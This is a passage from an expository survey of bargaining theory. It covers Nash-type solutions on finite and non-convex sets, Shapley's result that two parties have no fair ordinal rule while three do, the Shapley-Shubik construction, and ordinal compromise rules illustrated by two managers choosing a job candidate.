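| d | 16 | 20% |
| e | 10 | 10% |

This rule picks c, even though moving from b to c raises party 2's utility by a third and cuts party 1's by more than half, because only the smaller fraction counts.

Tanaka and Nagahisa prove that their rule is the only one on finite lists that satisfies five axioms. Symmetry and scale invariance are much as before. Independence now applies only when removing outcomes leaves each party's best available utility unchanged. The rule would violate the axiom without that restriction. Suppose party 1 adds a sixth candidate worth 20 to itself and 0.1 to party 2. Nobody would expect the managers to hire this person, but party 1's best utility is now 20, so c gives party 1 only 20% of its best. The rule switches to b, whose smaller fraction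 is still 30%. Anyone who can add names to the shortlist can therefore influence the result, which is a serious objection to the rule when the parties draw up the list themselves.

The fourth axiom is a new version of monotonicity, the property that made Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule attractive. In the original version, adding outcomes must not hurt one party if the other party's best stays the same. The Japanese version of the paper, 長久 and 田中 (2002), *Kalai-Smorodinsky解の公理化*, gives an example where this fails. Disagreement is worth (0, 0), and the three outcomes are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 2). The rule picks (1, 2). If (1.5, 1.5) is added, each party's best is still 3, but the rule switches to the new outcome and party 2's utility drops from 2 to 1.5.

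The replacement axiom concerns the least that each party gets from any chosen outcome. If an enlarged list leaves each party's best unchanged and contains an outcome that gives everyone more than their old minimum, then everyone's minimum must rise. In the example, (1.5, 1.5) does not give party 2 more than its old minimum of 2, so the axiom allows party 2 to lose. This guarantee is much weaker than the original one.

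The last axiom is continuity, and it conflicts with Pareto-optimality. Suppose the managers find another candidate, c*, worth (4, 5). Party 1 is indifferent between c and c*, and party 2 prefers c*, so hiring c would be wasteful. But both give party 1 40% of its best, so the rule returns both. Deleting wasteful outcomes from the answer would violate continuity. If c is replaced with a candidate worth slightly more than 4 to both managers, the rule picks that candidate alone. As the extra amount shrinks to zero, continuity requires the rule to keep picking that candidate, even though c* is better in the limit. Tanaka and Nagahisa conclude that no rule satisfies both their five axioms and full Pareto-optimality. For an actual appointment, the managers should delete c, since recommending a wasteful outcome is a more serious defect than violating continuity.

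### Insisting on a single answer

Non-convex sets also arise in problems that don't involve a short list of outcomes. Xu and Yoshihara credit the economist Robert Bishop with noticing in 1960 that two firms with unequal costs can face a non-convex set of possible profits if they are not allowed to pay each other. Many theorists have tried to preserve Nash's single answer for problems like this.

They cannot keep all of Nash's axioms. Mariotti reports Joseph Greenberg's result that, on comprehensive sets, a rule that always gives one answer and satisfies weak Pareto-optimality, symmetry and independence must give both parties equal gains in utility. That rule depends on the units in which utility is measured, so it violates scale invariance.

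Zhou (1997), in *The Nash Bargaining Theory with Non-Convex Problems*, drops symmetry. As on convex sets, the rule then chooses among the outcomes that maximise a weighted Nash product. If the managers squared party 2's utility before multiplying, they would choose d, with 2 × 64 = 128, over e with 100 and b with 81. A weighted product reasonably describes bargaining between unequal parties, but someone has to supply the weights.

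Weights alone may not break every tie. Hans Peters and Dries Vermeulen, who also drop symmetry but allow several answers, derive rules that maximise one weighted product and then apply another to the outcomes still tied. In *On Iterated Nash Bargaining Solutions*, Qin, Tan and Wong (2023) describe the single-answer versions of such rules for a family of problems that need not be convex. For example, if the candidates are worth (1, 2) and (2, 1), both have a product of 2 under equal weights. If the second round counts only party 1's utility, the rule selects (2, 1), which violates symmetry by favouring party 1.

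John Conley and Simon Wilkie (1996) keep a single answer without favouring anyone. They first find Nash's solution as if lotteries were available, then draw a straight line to it from the disagreement point and select the farthest available point on that line. For the managers, the line runs from the origin to (6.21, 5.44), and no candidate lies on it. If the managers could discard utility, the method would select (4, 3.5), which amounts to hiring c and then making party 2 slightly worse off for no benefit. The method gives sensible results only when the available set has few gaps, and the managers' list has too many.

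Other extensions of Nash's solution rely on geometry that a finite list lacks. *Extending the Nash Solution to Choice Problems with Reference Points* (Sudhölter and Zarzuelo, 2012), for example, uses the tangent at each point of a smooth boundary, which a finite set of points does not have. For finite lists, the choice is between accepting ties and deciding in advance whom they should favour.

### The concession game

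Researchers who build negotiating software routinely face finite lists of outcomes. One of them, De Jonge, takes a different approach in *A new bargaining solution for finite offer spaces* (2023), asking how far a program should concede to its opponent. The paper builds on his earlier work with Dongmo Zhang, which models this decision as a "concession game" where each agent chooses how far it is willing to concede.

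Suppose there are two possible offers, worth (60, 40) and (40, 60) to the two agents. Each agent can either hold out for its favourite or be ready to give way. If both hold out, there is no deal. If both are ready to give way, either offer may result, so each agent gets 50 on average.

| | Agent 2 holds out | Agent 2 gives way |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 holds out | 0, 0 | 60, 40 |
| Agent 1 gives way | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

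A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. This game has two equilibria in which one agent holds out and the other gives way. It also has a third, in which each agent holds out with probability 0.2. Each agent's expected payoff is then 48, and the talks fail 4% of the time. It is difficult to decide which equilibrium the agents should play.

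De Jonge assumes that each agent takes the role of agent 1 half the time and agent 2 the other half. Each agent then gets an average of 50 from either of the first two equilibria, so both are better than the third. More generally, an equilibrium worth u1 to one role and u2 to the other gives each agent (u1 + u2)/2 on average. Purely selfish agents should therefore usually aim for the largest sum of utilities, whereas Nash's solution maximises the product.

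The paper presents its solution as the first for finite sets of offers, but earlier papers by Mariotti (1998) and Tanaka and Nagahisa (2002) also cover finite problems, as their titles indicate. The paper's new element is its use of equilibrium play and changing roles to justify a choice.

Much also depends on the assumption about roles. In the managers' case, the sum and the product both select b, which has the largest total, 12. But doubling party 2's units raises e's total to 21 and b's only to 15, so the sum then selects e, while the product still selects b. Adding utilities therefore requires a common scale. An agent that takes both roles can provide one because it adds up its own results, provided that a point is worth the same to it in either role.

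The agents must also take each role almost equally often. Suppose an agent expects to be party 1 in a fraction r of its negotiations and party 2 in the rest. It prefers b to e if 9r + 3(1 − r) is greater than r + 10(1 − r), that is, if r exceeds 7/15, or about 47%. If one agent is party 1 40% of the time and its opponent is party 1 60% of the time, the first wants e and the second wants b, so they must bargain again.

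The organisers of a tournament can make the assumption true by having every program play both sides of every scenario. A firm whose software buys on some days and sells on others might come close. The two managers don't come close, even if they fill a hundred vacancies together, because changing roles would mean taking on each other's preferences, and each manager keeps their own from one appointment to the next. Unless gains and losses balance out over future lists, party 2 has no selfish reason to accept b today just because it has the largest sum.

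## Rankings on a continuum: why two parties have no fair rule and three do

In the tariff talks between the European Union and a candidate country, the parties can settle on any rate t between 0 and 1, so they have a continuum of agreements without drawing lots. But they may lack cardinal utilities. Suppose an arbitrator knows only that the country wants a high rate, that the Union wants a low one, and that each finds its worst rate exactly as bad as a breakdown. The game theorist Lloyd Shapley proved that no fair rule can work from this information alone. With three parties, a fair rule exists.

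### The case for ordinal invariance

Ordinal invariance requires that no order-preserving change of a party's utility changes the chosen outcome. Let F be the rule, S the set of available utility pairs and d the disagreement point, and let φ relabel each party's utility with an increasing function, possibly a different one for each party. The requirement is then

F(φ(S), φ(d)) = φ(F(S, d)).

Scale invariance demands the same thing, but only for changes of zero and unit.

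Nash's rule violates this requirement when the parties rank only definite tariffs. Replacing the country's utility t with √t preserves its ranking but lowers the recommended tariff from one half to one third. The rule is ordinally invariant if the preferences are expected-utility preferences over lotteries, as de Clippel (2009) emphasises.

*An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* gives a more general reason for the requirement, which is that the more relabellings a rule is unaffected by, the fewer assumptions it requires about what utility numbers mean. A rule unaffected by all of them requires only the assumption that higher numbers go with better outcomes.

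In *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games*, Shapley (1967) took the opposite view that a theory of bargaining should need more than rankings, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want something as well as what they want. He proved that, for two parties, a theory based on rankings alone yields almost no recommendations.

### Shapley's proof for two parties

The tariff talks, which Kıbrıs also uses to illustrate the argument, make the proof short.

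1. Give the country utility u1 = t and the Union utility u2 = 1 − t. The tariffs then fill the line u1 + u2 = 1, and disagreement is at (0, 0).

2. Replace u1 by u1², and u2 by 1 − (1 − u2)². Both functions increase between 0 and 1, so the rankings stay the same. A tariff of t is now worth t² to the country and 1 − t² to the Union. These numbers still add up to 1, and they cover the whole line as t runs from 0 to 1. Disagreement stays at (0, 0). The diagram therefore looks exactly as it did before.

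3. A rule that works from the diagram must pick the same point both times. Ordinal invariance says that it must also pick the same tariff both times. But every tariff strictly between 0 and 1 has moved. A tariff of one half, for example, has gone from (1/2, 1/2) to (1/4, 3/4). Only (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) have stayed where they were, so the rule must pick one of those three.

An arbitrator who ignored this and always recommended the midpoint of the line would set a tariff of 50% with the first set of numbers and about 71% with the second, even though neither party's wishes had changed.

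The same result holds for other two-party problems. Suppose the frontier is any downward-sloping curve, and scale party 1's utility so that its best is 1. Then relabel party 2's utility at each point on the frontier as 1 minus party 1's utility there. The curve becomes the line u1 + u2 = 1. Every such problem is thus a relabelling of the tariff talks, and an invariant rule must treat them all alike. Either it always gives the same party the most it can get without making the other worse off than under disagreement, or it always recommends a breakdown. In *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, Safra and Samet mention one more invariant choice, the point (1, 1), which would give both parties their best at once but which they can't reach.

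Letting a rule return several outcomes made Nash's axioms workable on a finite list, but it doesn't help much with this problem. With powers other than squares, a relabelling can move any point inside the line to any other. A rule that returns one of these points must therefore return them all, which doesn't help the parties choose among them.

According to the introduction of *Utility comparison and the theory of games*, the argument doesn't depend on probabilities or uncertainty. It rules out neither cardinal utilities nor certain systems between cardinal and ordinal ones.

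### Why the proof needs infinitely many outcomes

Squaring can shift every point inside the line because there is always room between a point and its neighbours. A finite ranked list has no such room. Suppose an increasing function maps the utility values on the list onto those same values. The highest value has to stay highest, because it must remain above all the rest. The second-highest must then stay second, and so on down to the bottom. The only order-preserving map of a finite ranked list onto itself leaves every item in place. (Countably infinite lists can go either way.)

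So no relabelling of the managers' five candidates can move a candidate to another point in the diagram while leaving the diagram unchanged. Candidate c is third for both managers whatever numbers represent the rankings, so "hire the candidate in the middle" is an even-handed rule that satisfies ordinal invariance. Kıbrıs notes that many ordinally invariant rules exist when there are finitely many alternatives.

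An interval of tariffs has no middle in this sense. Each party ranks infinitely many tariffs above 50% and infinitely many below it, and the same is true of 71%. 50% is in the middle only if we measure tariffs as well as ranking them.

### What a third party adds

Now suppose three parties divide something, with the surface u1 + u2 + u3 = 1 and disagreement at (0, 0, 0). The only relabelling that leaves this surface in place is the one that leaves every utility unchanged. If party 3 gets 0, the other two face the line u1 + u2 = 1, so party 1's relabelling determines party 2's, just as squaring u1 determined 1 − (1 − u2)² above. Party 1's relabelling determines party 3's in the same way, and party 2's must also fit party 3's. All three fit only if everyone uses the same function m, with m(x) + m(1 − x) = 1. Agreements that give something to all three parties then require m(x) + m(y) = m(x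 + y). The only increasing function that satisfies this and m(1) = 1 is m(x) = x.

With two parties, a matching distortion of one party's utility scale can make any distortion of the other's undetectable. A third party makes it detectable, provided that this party has something at stake and can trade with each of the others. Yves Sprumont showed in 2000 that Shapley's construction is generally impossible for more than two parties.

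That removes the obstacle, but it doesn't supply a rule. The best-known rule first appeared, without attribution, in a 1982 book by Martin Shubik. Later writers credit it to Shapley, or to Shapley and Shubik, and call it the Shapley-Shubik rule.

1. Take the disagreement point as a reference point a = (a1, a2, a3). Find the point b for which (a1, b2, b3), (b1, a2, b3) and (b1, b2, a3) all lie on the Pareto surface. Each of these is a deal between two parties that leaves the third at its reference level, and each party gets the same from both of its deals.

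2. The point b is out of reach, because it promises all three parties what any two could have only by leaving out the third. Use b as the new reference point and find the next point in the same way. This one falls short of the surface.

3. Keep going. The points land alternately above and below the surface, and they converge to a point on it, which is the solution.

The construction depends on there being exactly one b for each a. If party 3 stays at a3 and party 1's share rises along the possible deals between parties 1 and 2, party 2's share falls. Party 3 could then get less in a deal with party 1 and more in a deal with party 2. Because one amount falls as the other rises, they are equal at exactly one point, which determines b.

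On the surface u1 + u2 + u3 = 1, the three coordinates are equal at every step. If the third party gets 0, the other two have 1 to share, so each coordinate of b is 1/2. If the third party gets 1/2, the other two have only 1/2 to share, so each coordinate of the next point is 1/4.

| Step | Each party's coordinate | Sum of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 3/2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
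| 3 | 3/8 | 9/8 |
| 4 | 5/16 | 15/16 |
| Limit | 1/3 | 1 |

Each step replaces x with (1 − x)/2, so the difference between x and 1/3 changes sign and halves. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, gives an equivalent procedure: each point from the third step on is the average of the two before it.

Each step depends only on whether certain points lie on the surface, and relabelling doesn't change which agreements lie on it. If we square party 1's utility, the first step gives (1/4, 1/2, 1/2) and the limit is (1/9, 1/3, 1/3), which is the same agreement as before expressed in the new utilities. Maximising the Nash product after the same relabelling would change the agreement, giving party 1 half of the total and the others a quarter each.

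If three people divide a sum of money and each cares only about their own share, the rule therefore recommends equal shares, however much each values an extra dollar. Kıbrıs suggests this might help explain why equal division is so prominent in bargaining experiments. He adds that he knew of no experiment with three parties, the only case the rule covers.

### Which axioms lead to the rule

The Shapley-Shubik rule doesn't always give the parties equal utility. In an example from Kıbrıs, three parties first share 24 units of utility, and the rule gives each of them 8. The example then removes some agreements, all of which gave party 1 less than the others. Parties 2 and 3 could previously get 12 each by leaving party 1 with nothing, but now they can get only 10 each. The agreement (8, 8, 8) is still available, but the rule's construction now runs through (14, 10, 10), (9, 5, 5) and (11.5,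 7.5, 7.5) and ends at about (10.7, 6.7, 6.7).

This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, since the parties lost only agreements they had not chosen. But those agreements seem relevant, because losing them leaves parties 2 and 3 less able to do well without party 1, and one would expect party 1 to benefit from that.

No ordinally invariant rule satisfies all of Nash's other axioms, so Kıbrıs weakens independence. He calls the two-party deals that appear in the construction, such as (0, 12, 12), the brace. His weaker axiom requires the choice to stay the same when outcomes are removed, but only if the original choice and the whole brace remain available. The Shapley-Shubik rule is the only one that satisfies this axiom along with ordinal invariance, Pareto-optimality and symmetry. If the axiom must also hold when a single point of the brace is removed, no rule satisfies all four.

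The proof resembles Nash's. Any three-party problem can be relabelled to move its brace onto that of the flat surface u1 + u2 + u3 = 1, which makes (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) the Shapley-Shubik solution. The union of the relabelled set and all the copies made by permuting the parties is symmetric, so any rule that satisfies the axioms must pick (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) from it. Cutting the union back to the relabelled set removes no point of the brace, so the rule must still pick (1/3, 1/3, 1/3).

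On these standard scales, everyone gains the same amount. Three rankings and the shape of the surface are thus enough to produce a common scale, which two parties' choices among lotteries could not provide. Equal gains on that scale may not be fair, though, because the scale reflects what each pair can achieve without the third party, which is a kind of bargaining power, and doesn't measure who would be more pleased.

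In *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2004) also arrives at the Shapley-Shubik rule, using monotonicity, the idea that parties should not lose when the set of available agreements grows. For three parties there are infinitely many ordinally invariant rules. Among those that are also Pareto-optimal and satisfy a monotonicity condition, only the Shapley-Shubik rule is symmetric. A stronger version of the condition leaves only dictatorial rules.

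### Four parties or more

With four parties, the construction can fail at the first step, because several points b may fit the same reference point. Sprumont found an example. Safra and Samet proved that at least one such point always exists, and they combine the matching points into one. If the reference point lies below the surface, they give each party the smallest amount it gets at any matching point, and if it lies above, the largest. Relabelling a party's utility doesn't change which of its amounts is smallest or largest, so the combined point is still ordinal. Repeating the step leads to a point on the surface, as before.

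Samet and Safra (2005), in *A family of ordinal solutions to bargaining problems with many players*, found a simpler extension, and with it a continuum of rules that are ordinally invariant, symmetric and efficient. Two parties have no acceptable rule, but larger groups have so many that an arbitrator for four parties who accepts these three requirements still needs a reason to choose among them.

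### Reaching the solution without an arbitrator

Vidal-Puga's *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (2015) describes a game that leads three parties close to the solution on their own. Party 1 makes an offer to party 2. If party 2 accepts, the deal is provisional, and party 3 can make either of them a counter-offer. If that party rejects it, the remaining party can make a last offer. A party outside a deal can usually force a renegotiation, which uses up a round. If a fixed number of rounds pass without agreement, the game ends in disagreement.

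The prediction is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing its own strategy at any point in the game, including points never reached. In it, parties 1 and 2 strike a provisional deal, party 3 offers party 1 exactly as much as party 1 already had, and party 1 switches.

The division depends on the number of rounds. When three parties divide one unit in a single round, the result is (1/2, 0, 1/2), so party 2 gets nothing. Two rounds give (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and three give (3/8, 1/4, 3/8). These points come from the Shapley-Shubik construction, and they approach equal shares only as the number of rounds grows.

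Party 1 gains nothing by switching, which shows how much the result depends on ties. To rule out other equilibria, Vidal-Puga assumes that the parties prefer to finish early. He also assumes that when party 3 is indifferent about whom to approach and intends to reopen the deal anyway, it makes the choice that hurts party 1 most. He defends this as a believable threat. The game never uses chance, even to decide who goes first, because parties who rank only definite outcomes have no way to evaluate a random draw.

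### Ways round the two-party result

Two parties can still get an answer if someone supplies information beyond the two rankings and the frontier.

O'Neill, Samet and colleagues (2001), in *Bargaining with an Agenda*, add a history. The set of available agreements grows over time, as when two partners divide their profits every quarter, and each agreement is final and serves as the disagreement point for the next. Suppose the parties apply Nash's rule to each small enlargement. As the steps shrink, the agreements form a smooth path along which party i gains utility at the rate

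1 / (n · ∂f/∂xi),

where n is the number of parties and f(x) is the time at which the utilities x first become available. The ratio of two parties' gains at any moment equals the rate at which they could trade utility with each other along the current frontier. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule leads to the same path.

The axioms behind this solution require only scale invariance, but the solution is ordinal for any number of parties, including two. Any smooth relabelling of utilities is almost linear over a very small step, so invariance to changes of zero and unit is enough to make the solution ordinal. In the two partners' case, each partner gets half of every new dollar along the path, whatever their utility functions for money.

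Shapley's proof fails for such problems because relabelling changes the earlier frontiers. Suppose a straight-line frontier grows from u1 + u2 = 0 to u1 + u2 = 1. The squares from the proof leave the final frontier in place but move the earlier ones. The frontier that ran from (1/2, 0) to (0, 1/2) now runs from (1/4, 0) to (0, 3/4). The relabelled problem has a different agenda, so its solution can be at (1/4, 3/4) instead of (1/2, 1/2).

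The same example shows the weakness of the approach. Two agendas with the same start and final frontier can produce very different agreements, so the parties have good reason to fight over the agenda first. O'Neill and colleagues take the agenda as given, but a single negotiation over one tariff may not have one.

Calvo Ramón and Peters (2005), in *Bargaining with ordinal and cardinal players*, consider negotiations that mix the two kinds of party. One cardinal party is enough to block Shapley's proof. Suppose we know the country's cardinal utility but only the Union's ranking. Relabelling the Union's utility can turn any frontier into the straight line, but after that, no relabelling that preserves the line can move a point on it. Fixing the country's worst and best outcomes at 0 and 1 leaves no freedom in its scale, and the Union's scale has to match it.

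An efficient rule that respects both descriptions must then give the country the same fraction of its best utility in every problem. Half is the obvious fraction, though the two descriptions don't require it. If the country's utility is √t, a tariff of 25% gives it half of its best utility. This rule depends only on which tariffs the Union prefers, not on how much the Union minds paying.

*Two-Person Bargaining Problems and Comparable Utility* (Myerson, 1977) instead weakens ordinal invariance, so that the rule has to be invariant only under enough relabellings to move any disagreement point to the origin. It also requires weak Pareto-optimality, gains for both parties, and a condition on problems that the parties solve in sequence. Any rule that satisfies all four conditions must equalise the parties' gains on some pair of utility scales.

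The theorem doesn't specify which scales to use, and the outcome depends on them. If the country's scale is t and the Union's is 1 − t, equal gains mean a tariff of 50%. If the country's scale is t² instead, they mean a tariff of about 62%. Applying the same relabelling to both scales doesn't change the tariff, since equal gains from zero stay equal. But choosing the original scales requires deciding which gain for one party matches a given gain for the other, and the rankings don't contain that information.

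An arbitrator can also ignore the utilities and measure the set of possible agreements instead. *Compromise by "multimatum"* scores a tariff by the share of all possible tariffs that a party ranks below it, and picks the tariff that maximises the lower of the two parties' scores. If equal ranges of tariffs count equally, the answer is 50%. Relabelling the utilities never changes this result, but the rule requires a way of measuring the set of outcomes, and there may be more than one. Suppose two neighbours are negotiating over a square shed with sides of up to 10 metres, and one wants it large and the other small. The compromise is a shed with sides of 5 metres if outcomes are measured by side length, but about 7.1 metres if they are measured by floor area, because half the maximum area is 50 square metres.

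## Rankings on a finite set: compromise rules

Although rankings cannot identify the middle of an interval of tariffs, they can identify the middle of the managers' list, because both managers rank c third. A bargaining rule also has to cover less convenient short lists, where the two rankings are not exact opposites, the number of candidates is even, or one manager prefers an empty post to most of the candidates.

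### Moving down the rankings in step

Under the unanimity compromise, both parties lower their demands together. At first each party accepts only its favourite outcome. If the favourites differ, each also accepts its second choice, then its third, and so on, until they both accept at least one outcome. The rule returns every outcome that both accept at that point.

The first manager accepts a, then adds b, then c. The second accepts e, then adds d, then c. Their lists first overlap at the third step, so they hire c. The rule ignores how strongly they feel, so it picks c even though b has the larger Nash product.

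A second definition of the same rule has no steps. Let vi(s) again be party i's score for s, the number of outcomes it ranks below s. The unanimity compromise picks every outcome s that maximises

min(v1(s), v2(s)),

which is the lower of the outcome's two scores. Candidate c scores 3 for both managers. Candidates b and d have a lower score of 2, and a and e have a lower score of 1.

The two definitions agree because an outcome's place on a party's list determines its score. The outcome in kth place on a list of m has m − k outcomes below it, so its score is m − k. Both parties have accepted an outcome by step k exactly when the lower of its two scores is at least m − k. The first outcomes that both parties accept are therefore those whose lower score is highest.

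If neither party is indifferent between any two outcomes, the rule returns at most two outcomes. Each party accepts only one new outcome per step, and every outcome the rule returns must be one that a party has just accepted, since otherwise the parties would have stopped earlier. The result is also Pareto-optimal, because the parties would have agreed earlier on any outcome they both prefer. Neither party gets an outcome far below the middle of its ranking, because two lists that each contain more than half of the outcomes must overlap.

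Leonid Hurwicz and Murat Sertel proposed the rule in 1997 as the "Kant-Rawls Social Compromise". The philosopher John Rawls judged institutions by how well they treat the worst-off, and the second definition applies that idea to places in a ranking. Brams and Kilgour describe the same descent as a procedure for bargainers in *Fallback bargaining* (2001), and add that the outcome may change if agreement does not require unanimity.

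### Outcomes that a party would refuse

Kıbrıs and Sertel compare the unanimity compromise with similar rules by holding one party's ranking fixed and changing the other's. Their examples apply to the managers. In the table, party 1 always ranks the outcomes in the order a, b, c, d, e, empty post.

| Party 2's ranking | Unanimity compromise | Rational compromise | Imputational compromise | Equal-area rule |
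|---|---|---|---|---|
| e, d, c, b, a, empty post | c | c | c | c |
| e, empty post, d, c, b, a | c and d | e | e | e |
| e, d, c, empty post, b, a | c | d | d | d |
| c, e, d, b, a, empty post | c | c | b | b and c |

In the second row, the unanimity compromise returns c and d, although party 2 would rather leave the post empty than hire either. Party 2 can block both appointments, so the recommendation works only if an arbitrator can impose it. The rational compromise avoids this by first deleting every outcome that some party finds worse than disagreement. Only e and the empty post remain, and both parties prefer e.

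Party 2 also does better under the rational compromise in the third row, where it would refuse a and b. Deleting them leaves c, d and e, with d in the middle. This advantage is realistic, since a party that minds disagreement less can usually hold out for more, but it also rewards bluffing. If party 2's true ranking is in the first row, it can move the result from c to d by pretending that it would refuse a and b. Kıbrıs and Sertel note that under each of these four rules, a party can sometimes gain by misreporting.

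The other two rules give different results in the last row. Both managers now prefer c to d and to e, so d and e are no longer Pareto-optimal. The imputational compromise deletes such outcomes as well, which leaves a, b and c, with b in the middle. The equal-area rule also chooses only among Pareto-optimal outcomes, but it still uses d and e to compare them. For each candidate, it counts the individually rational outcomes that each party prefers to it, and it selects the candidate for which the two counts are closest. Party 1 prefers one outcome to b, and party 2 prefers three. For c, the counts are two and zero. The difference is 2 in both cases, so the rule returns both b and c.

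One reason to ignore d and e is that nobody would hire them in this case. But party 2 ranks both between c and b, which may mean that it would mind the move from c to b more than its ranking of a, b and c alone suggests.

### What the axioms require

Kıbrıs and Sertel prove that the unanimity compromise is the only rule that satisfies a set of five axioms, including anonymity, Pareto optimality and neutrality. Neutrality means that the outcomes' names don't matter.

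The fourth axiom, monotonicity, is a weaker form of Tanaka and Nagahisa's. Suppose outcomes are added to the list, and every party prefers all of them to its worst outcome among those the rule chose before. Then each party's worst chosen outcome must improve. These four axioms determine the first row of the table.

1. Start with only a, e and the empty post. Pareto-optimality rules out the empty post. Candidates a and e are mirror images, so a neutral and anonymous rule must return both.

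2. Add b and d. Party 1's worst chosen outcome was e and party 2's was a, and each party prefers both newcomers to its own. Everything the rule now chooses must therefore beat e for party 1 and a for party 2. Only b and d do, and by symmetry the rule returns both.

3. Add c. Party 1 prefers it to d, and party 2 prefers it to b. Everything the rule chooses must now beat d for party 1 and b for party 2, and only c does.

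The fifth axiom, preference replacement invariance, extends this result to rankings that do not mirror each other. It applies when the worst chosen outcome has the same place in both rankings. Suppose one party's ranking then changes so that its favourite among the chosen outcomes still ranks above everything it did before, and perhaps above more, while any other chosen outcome ranks above exactly the same outcomes as before. The axiom requires the rule to make the same choice.

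In the last row of the table, for example, c has risen from third to first in party 2's ranking, so the rule must still pick c. In the third row, the empty post has moved up, but c still has a, b and the empty post below it, so the rule must again pick c. The rational compromise violates the axiom by switching to d.

All four rules in the table agree whenever the two rankings mirror each other, so the case for the unanimity compromise over the others depends on this fifth axiom. It is the least obvious of the five. In the last row, c is party 2's favourite but only party 1's third choice, and party 1 could fairly object that party 2 concedes nothing.

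To characterize the rational compromise, Kıbrıs and Sertel require preference replacement invariance only when both parties prefer every agreement to disagreement. They also add an axiom that outcomes worse than disagreement for at least one party must not affect the choice. The rational compromise is the only rule that satisfies the resulting axioms. Bargainers who can walk away have a good reason to accept the added axiom, but an arbitrator who can impose a decision may prefer the original five axioms.

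### Two familiar axioms that fail

Preference replacement invariance is a weak form of Maskin monotonicity, which requires a chosen outcome to stay chosen as long as no party moves another outcome above it. The compromise rules violate Maskin monotonicity. In the last row of the table, the unanimity compromise picks c. Suppose a moves up to second place in party 2's ranking. Outcome c is still party 2's favourite and party 1's third choice, so neither party has moved another outcome above it. But a is now first for party 1 and second for party 2, so the rule switches to a.

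Kıbrıs and Sertel defend the switch by arguing that a has become the better-balanced agreement. A rule based only on whether c had fallen in the rankings would not take this into account.

*Compromise by "multimatum"* gives an example in which the failure is harder to accept. Two parties choose a point between 0 and 1, and each wants it as close as possible to its own ideal. If their ideals are 0 and 1, the compromise is 1/2. If the second party's ideal then moves to 1/2, the compromise moves to 1/3, so that party no longer gets the point that has become its ideal.

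Maskin proved that a designer can construct a game whose Nash equilibria always produce exactly a rule's outcomes only if the rule satisfies his condition. Games played in stages can still produce the outcomes of a rule that fails it, and *Compromising on Compromise Rules* (2021) proposes three such procedures based on shortlists.

The compromise rules also violate independence of irrelevant alternatives. If a and b withdraw from the managers' original list, leaving c, d and e, all four rules switch from c to d. The withdrawal of party 1's two best candidates therefore moves the agreement towards party 2.

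A case with three candidates shows that no reasonable rule based on rankings can avoid this. Suppose party 1 ranks the candidates x, z, y and party 2 ranks them z, y, x.

1. If only x and y are available, each party prefers a different one, so a neutral and anonymous rule must return both. The same holds for x and z.

2. From all three, a Pareto-optimal rule cannot return y, because both parties prefer z.

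3. If the rule returns x, with or without z, then independence requires it to return x alone once z withdraws. But from x and y it must return both. If the rule returns only z, independence requires it to return z alone once y withdraws, and from x and z it must also return both.

Cardinal utilities remove the contradiction. Both parties prefer z to y, so z has the larger Nash product, and x cannot tie with both y and z.

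Wilkie and Conley prove a related result about the ordinal Nash solution of Rubinstein and colleagues, which uses each party's ranking of lotteries. Its four axioms are Pareto-optimality, ordinal invariance, ordinal symmetry and a version of independence. Rubinstein and colleagues assumed infinitely many basic outcomes, and Wilkie and Conley show that this assumption was necessary, because no rule satisfies the four axioms on any finite domain, or even on the lotteries over a finite set of outcomes. This does not conflict with de Clippel's theorem about lotteries over finite lists, which uses different axioms.

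### Counting only efficient outcomes

Wilkie and Conley replace independence with a weaker axiom, under which only outcomes that are not Pareto-optimal are irrelevant. The four axioms are then consistent, and only the solution that Wilkie and Conley call the ordinal egalitarian solution satisfies them, both on finite lists of outcomes and on lotteries over those outcomes.

In the draft paper *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution and the Ordinal Interpretation of Gauthier's Arbitration*, Radzvilas (2017) explains how the solution works on a finite list. For each Pareto-optimal agreement, the parties count how many agreements each of them would have preferred, and they choose the Pareto-optimal agreement for which the two numbers are closest. If two agreements tie, the parties choose between them by a fair draw. The managers would hire c from the original list. If a withdrew,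 they would toss a coin between c and d.

Radzvilas objects that the draw requires information about the parties' attitudes to lotteries, which the rankings of the candidates do not contain. Given the managers' utilities, for example, a coin toss between c and d is worth 3 to party 1 and 6 to party 2, but a toss between b and e is worth 5 and 6.5. An arbitrator who knew only the rankings would recommend the first draw without knowing that both managers prefer the second.

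Radzvilas's own rule adapts a proposal from the philosopher David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986), which was to make the largest relative concession, measured in cardinal utility, as small as possible. Radzvilas instead divides the number of outcomes that a party prefers to the agreement by the number that it prefers to disagreement, and chooses the agreement for which the two parties' fractions are closest. For candidate c, each manager's fraction is two fifths.

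This does not always give a single answer. If two people divide a cake cut into five pieces, the 3–2 and 2–3 splits tie. Radzvilas leaves the tie in place unless the parties' attitudes to lotteries are known.

Equalising concessions can also be inefficient. In the last row of the table, party 1 gives up three of five outcomes under d and party 2 gives up two, while under c party 1 gives up two and party 2 gives up none. The concessions are closer to equal under d, but both managers prefer c. Radzvilas avoids the problem by considering only agreements that divide the whole of a resource, which are all Pareto-optimal. On a general list, someone has to delete the inefficient outcomes first. In this example, the rule then picks b, as the imputational compromise does.

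### Moving down a list of demands

The rules so far start from a ready-made list of complete agreements. *An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) instead starts from each party's separate demands and uses logic to work out which are compatible.

In their example, a couple plans next year's budget. The husband wants a new car and, less strongly, a holiday in their own country. The wife most wants a trip to Europe, then a new kitchen, then to avoid a loan. Both accept that they can take only one holiday and that the car and the trip to Europe together would require a loan.

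The couple move down their lists together, each adding one demand at a time. The car and the trip to Europe are compatible. The next pair is the domestic holiday and the kitchen, and the domestic holiday conflicts with the trip, so they stop. They then keep any remaining demand that belongs to every deal still among the best. That includes the kitchen but not avoiding a loan, so they buy the car, go to Europe, redo the kitchen and borrow the money.

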